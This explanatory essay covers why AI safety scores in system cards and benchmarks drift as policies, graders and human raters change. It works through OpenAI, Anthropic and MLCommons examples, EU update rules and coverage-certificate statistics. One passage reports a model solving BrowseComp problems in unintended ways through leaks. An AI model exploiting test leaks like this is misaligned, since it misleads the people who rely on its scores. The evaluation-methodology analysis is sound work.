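AI companies publish system cards, which describe the safety tests they ran on a new model. A typical safety score in these cards is the share of the model's replies that a grader, usually another language model, labels acceptable under the company's policy. These safety scores are not coverage figures. The policy and the grader together form a harm standard, and both change from card to card.

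OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) warns that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change. OpenAI lists some older models in the same table as the new one, which makes comparisons within the table fairly safe. But if an older model's score differs from the one in its original card, the table doesn't show why. OpenAI uses the latest version of each older model, so the model may have changed as well as the test.

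A company could separate the effect of a new grader from the effect of new replies by keeping the replies from the original test and grading them again. Suppose a model scored 0.92 at launch and 0.88 in a later report. If the new grader gives the launch replies 0.89, the change of grader accounts for 0.03 of the 0.04 drop. The remaining 0.01 comes from differences in the replies, which could be due to an updated model, different prompts or chance.

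The August card also uses two harm standards. OpenAI applies stricter limits to users it believes are under 18, for example on sexual content and eating disorders, and publishes separate scores for them. A reply that is acceptable for an adult can be unacceptable for a teenager, so neither score can replace the other.

In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* card, the grading on one test did not match the company's written policy. The model scored 0.868 on hate, compared with 0.927 and 0.943 for two earlier models. OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate disallowed content. Its policies permit such translations, so the test had counted acceptable replies as violations. OpenAI left the score in the table and explained it in a footnote. Without the footnote, a reader would have concluded that the model produced more hateful content than the earlier ones.

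Test names don't reliably show whether two tests are the same. In the *GPT-5.5 Instant* card, OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" tests to remove overlaps and renamed its "violence" test "gore" without changing its content. A reader who matches scores by name would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had dropped the violence test, and might compare the new merged score with an old score for hate alone. Giving each test a version number would prevent both mistakes.

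A new harm category is easier to handle if the company also tests the old model on it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published in October 2025, describes new tests for risks that included emotional reliance on the chatbot, and compares the August and October versions of the company's default model. Such a comparison is sound if it puts both versions through the new tests, even though the original card has no score for the category.

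Anthropic's cards show similar changes. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 introduced harder tests of the model's safeguards. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its tests of long conversations to keep up with new kinds of attack, and described the model's overall performance as comparable to Claude Sonnet 4.6's. That comparison is informative only if Anthropic ran the updated tests on both models.

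*Section 8*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the largest apparent effect of a grader. According to the summary, the share of appropriate replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm rose from 64% for Opus 4.6 to 94% for Mythos Preview. It attributes the improvement to updated graders that check, among other things, whether the model refers people to crisis services. The summary doesn't specify whether Anthropic regraded Opus 4.6 with the updated graders. If it did, the gain is real under the new standard. If the 64% came from the old graders, we can't tell how much of the 30-point gain is due to the model.

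In the card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic corrected the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 82.62% to 82.07%. A better checking procedure had found 11 problems that the model solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still solved five. BrowseComp tests capability, but a changelog with the old score, the new score and the reason for the change would work equally well for safety scores.

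### Benchmark versions and official guidance

A public benchmark can make its standard easier to identify than a company's private test. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs AILuminate, a benchmark that grades chatbots from "poor" to "excellent". MLCommons publishes results under a version number and a language. Most grades depend on how a system compares with a reference, which combines the two open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters that were safest on the benchmark. A system is "good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating replies as the reference, "fair" above 1.5 times and "poor" above three times.

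A relative grade can stay the same under some changes of standard. If a stricter grader finds twice as many violations for both the system and the reference, the ratio between them doesn't change. But suppose the system violates the rules in 2% of replies and the reference in 1.5%, a ratio of 1.3. If a new harm category adds 1 percentage point to the system's rate and 0.3 to the reference's, the ratio rises to 1.7 and the grade drops from "good" to "fair".

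The grade can also drop when neither the system nor the standard has changed. If safer small models appear and the reference's rate falls to 0.6%, the same system has a ratio of 3.3 and becomes "poor". An AILuminate grade therefore can't be interpreted without a date and a version. MLCommons built the grader from several open safety models, and its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists the grader's errors among the sources of uncertainty. It also cautions that a good grade does not mean a system is "risk free".

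Most published results come with much less information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Documentation for the median benchmark was 10.7% complete, and 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had published a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

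Reuel and colleagues propose tracing every score through five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite index, a single benchmark, a part of that benchmark and a metric. For safety scores, the record would also need the version of the policy and the grader. If either differs, two scores can both be the "percentage of safe replies" on the same prompts but measure different things.

Official guidance has only begun to cover such matters. In early 2026, the US standards agency NIST requested comments, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on draft guidance for choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analyzing and reporting results. NAAIMES (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, excludes the interpretation of results and tests of safeguards, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. It therefore gives evaluators no advice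 on whether last year's refusal score applies under this year's policy.

#### The EU's duty to update

The EU has rules that come closer to an expiry condition. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers large-scale risks such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Signatories agree to give the EU's AI Office a report that explains why a model's risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer must update the report and add a changelog, version number and date. Signing is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission's enforcement powers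 began on 2 August 2026.

These rules don't clearly cover a changed definition of harm. Besides the conditions a developer has listed, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* gives examples of other grounds for an update, such as new capabilities, serious incidents, and developments that undermine the "external validity" of evaluations, meaning how well test results predict the model's behaviour outside the test. A stricter definition of harm can change how people classify that behaviour without changing the behaviour itself. A broad clause about assessments that have become materially inaccurate might still apply. Developers also have to update the reports on their most capable models every six months, but not if the model hasn't changed. A developer could remove the doubt by listing a revised harm standard among the conditions that end its justification.

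Developers must also describe how they scored their evaluations and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can show an official what a test looks like, but they reveal little about drift. If 10% of the labels would change under a new standard, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five would.

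### When the raters change along with the models

Even if the prompts, rating scale and written definitions stay the same, a comparison over time can fail because different people do the rating. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, tested two generations of models on the same 726 adversarial prompts, half with images and half without. Seventeen people rated the first generation's replies on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful", and twelve people rated the second generation's.

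The study counts an attack as successful when a rater finds any harm at all. By this measure the newer GPT and Claude models did worse than their predecessors, and Ford and colleagues call the change "alignment drift". The table splits the ratings by severity. (Some success rates in the paper disagree with each other, so these figures come from its counts of individual ratings.)

| Older → newer model | Any harm | Mildly harmful | Moderately harmful or worse |
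|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19.2% → 26.6% | 4.0% → 13.9% | 15.2% → 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 10.7% → 19.1% | 4.9% → 11.0% | 5.7% → 8.2% |
| Pixtral 12B → Large | 62.4% → 54.9% | 9.0% → 11.5% | 53.4% → 43.4% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Omni | 38.6% → 33.9% | 7.8% → 7.0% | 30.9% → 26.9% |

GPT-5 looks less safe than GPT-4o only because of the "mildly harmful" ratings. If an attack had to cause at least moderate harm to count, GPT-5 would look safer. Ford and colleagues found that raters disagreed most often about the line between "not at all" and "mildly" harmful, which is where a new group of raters could most easily change the result.

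#### What the statistics can separate

Apparently no rater judged both generations, since an appendix reports 29 participants, the sum of the two groups' sizes, 17 and 12. If the second group was stricter, every newer model would look worse than it is, and readers could not detect this from the ratings alone.

The researchers used a mixed model, a statistical method that estimates how strict each rater is. NIST recommends related methods for measuring the uncertainty of benchmark scores. In this study, individual strictness had a standard deviation of 0.60 on the log-odds scale. If both groups are random draws from the same population, the difference between their average strictness has a standard deviation of

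0.60 × √(1/17 + 1/12) = 0.23

This accounts for nearly all of the standard error of about 0.24 that the study reports when it compares a newer model with GPT-4o. Comparisons between GPT-4o and the other older models, which the same people rated, have standard errors of only 0.06 or 0.07. (The paper notes that the model's fitting procedure did not fully converge, so all these estimates are approximate.)

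For Claude with text-only prompts, estimated harmfulness rose by 0.23 from one generation to the next. Two random groups of raters would often differ by that much. For GPT with image prompts, it rose by 1.43, which is too much to explain by which raters happened to take part. But that calculation assumes the two groups had the same training and came from the same population. If the second group had learned to apply the scale more strictly, that could have caused a shift of any size.

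Some conclusions hold however strict each group of raters was. GPT's estimated harmfulness fell by 0.72 for text-only prompts but rose for image prompts, whereas a uniformly stricter group would have raised both. The difference between the two changed by about 2.15. Because the raters didn't know which replies came from image prompts, this change most likely reflects the models. The study therefore supports the claim that image prompts became more effective against GPT relative to text prompts. It gives weaker support to the claim that GPT became less safe overall.

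The refusal data also suggest that at least part of the change is real. Raters marked 63% of their GPT-4o ratings as standard refusals, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. A refusal is very unlikely to be even mildly harmful, so a model that refuses less gives raters more chances to use that grade. After excluding refusals and ratings of moderate harm or worse, "mildly harmful" made up 18% of the remaining ratings for GPT-4o and 16% for GPT-5, so the second group of raters was not obviously quicker to call an ordinary answer mildly harmful.

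Ford and colleagues could have tested this directly by giving the 12 new raters a few hundred of the old replies. Any difference between the old and new ratings of those replies would come from the raters, and the researchers could have subtracted it from the apparent change in the models.

### What a certificate should name

To account for these problems, a certificate should state the harm standard and its version, the labeler, the input population and the date. The input population matters because a test set may differ greatly from ordinary use. For example, OpenAI deliberately built its main safety tests from difficult conversations and states that the error rates do not represent normal traffic. The certificate should also report overall and unsafe-class coverage, and specify a condition under which it expires.

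#### Relabelling 500 items

After a small revision to its rules, a platform may want to know how much of its old coverage figure still holds. Suppose it draws 500 random comments labeled in December, and moderators relabel them under the January rules. Ten labels (2%) change.

The true share could be higher, since the sample may be lucky. The 95% upper limit is the share p at which ten or fewer changes would occur in only 5% of samples:

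Σ C(500, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)^(500 − k) = 0.05, for k from 0 to 10

where C(500, k) is the number of ways to choose k comments out of 500. The solution is about 3.4%. Lost coverage cannot exceed the share of changed labels, so if the filter covered 90% of December labels, it covers at least

90% − 3.4% = 86.6%

of January labels, with 95% confidence. This assumes that the mix of comments has stayed the same. It also treats 90% as the filter's real coverage in December, not just its target. If that figure comes from a small test, its own uncertainty lowers the limit further.

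The calculation doesn't use the filter's prediction sets, so the same 500 comments give a limit for every filter that the platform calibrated on the December labels. For a single filter, the platform can also count misses directly. If the sets miss the January label for 55 of the 500 comments, measured coverage is 89%, and true coverage is at least about 86% with 95% confidence. This lower bound doesn't depend on the December coverage being right.

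#### A separate sample for the unsafe class

The same 500 comments provide very little information about unsafe-class coverage. If 1% of comments were unsafe in December, the sample contains about five unsafe comments. Suppose the ten changed labels all went from safe to unsafe, and the filter gives all ten comments the set {safe}. The sample now has 15 unsafe comments. If coverage of the original five is 90%, unsafe-class coverage is 4.5/15, or 30%, while overall coverage has fallen by only two points.

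Even if none of the 500 labels changes, the 95% upper limit on the share that would change is still 0.6% of all comments. If that many safe comments had become unsafe and the filter missed them all, they would make up 37% of the new unsafe class, and coverage for that class could be as low as 56%.

A platform therefore needs a separate random sample of comments that are unsafe under the new rules, including ones the filter didn't flag. If the sample has 200 comments and the prediction sets for 170 of them include "unsafe", coverage in the sample is 85%, and true coverage is at least about 80% with 95% confidence. If 1% of all comments are unsafe, moderators would need to read about 20,000 random comments to find 200 unsafe ones, or fewer with the weighted sampling described earlier.

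#### A control under the old rules

The new rules may not account for all ten changed labels. The platform may have hired new moderators since December, and any two moderators sometimes disagree. The platform can check this by having other current moderators relabel the same comments, or a random sample of them, under the December rules.

If only one label out of 500 differs from the December original in this control, the revision probably explains most of the ten changes. If nine differ, the new rules have had little visible effect, and the platform should check how often its moderators disagreed in December. If they already disagreed on about 2% of comments, little has changed. If they disagreed on only 0.4%, the moderators have probably changed, and the old certificate would be out of date even for a customer who still wants the December rules.

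The 86.6% limit holds in all these cases, because it counts every changed label, whatever the cause. The control helps the platform decide what to fix, since rewriting an unclear rule won't help if the new contractor has trained its moderators differently.

Platforms have to plan for such a control. Moderators who have worked under new rules for a year may no longer apply the old ones as their predecessors did. The provider of a labelling model may also have withdrawn the old version, as Jigsaw will do with Perspective at the end of December. A platform should save the rules, the individual votes and, where possible, the model before it changes any of them.

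#### When the certificate ends

With the two samples above, the platform's certificate could look like this.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm standard | Hate speech rules, version 3.1, in force from 10 January |
| Labeler | Three trained moderators from one contractor, by majority vote |
| Input population | Random English-language comments posted in January |
| Date of labelling | 1 to 14 February |
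| Overall coverage | 89% of 500 comments; at least 86% with 95% confidence |
| Unsafe-class coverage | 85% of 200 unsafe comments; at least 80% with 95% confidence |
| Ends | When the rules, the contractor or the voting method changes, when a monthly relabelling check raises an alarm, or on 31 July |

The fixed end date is there in case the standard changes without anyone noticing. It limits how long a customer might rely on a figure that is no longer true, but it does not guarantee that the standard will stay the same until July.

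Ending the certificate with every edit would be impractical, since some edits only correct a spelling or rename a category. The platform can amend it after relabelling a sample, as in the 500-comment example, and publish the lower figure with a new version number. The losses can add up over several revisions. If each of three revisions changes at most 3.4% of labels, the lower limit on coverage falls from 90% to 79.8%, and the chance that at least one of the three estimates is wrong can be as high as 15%. The platform can avoid this by comparing each new set of labels with the original December labels instead of the previous revision's, so that a comment banned in one revision and allowed again in the next counts as unchanged.
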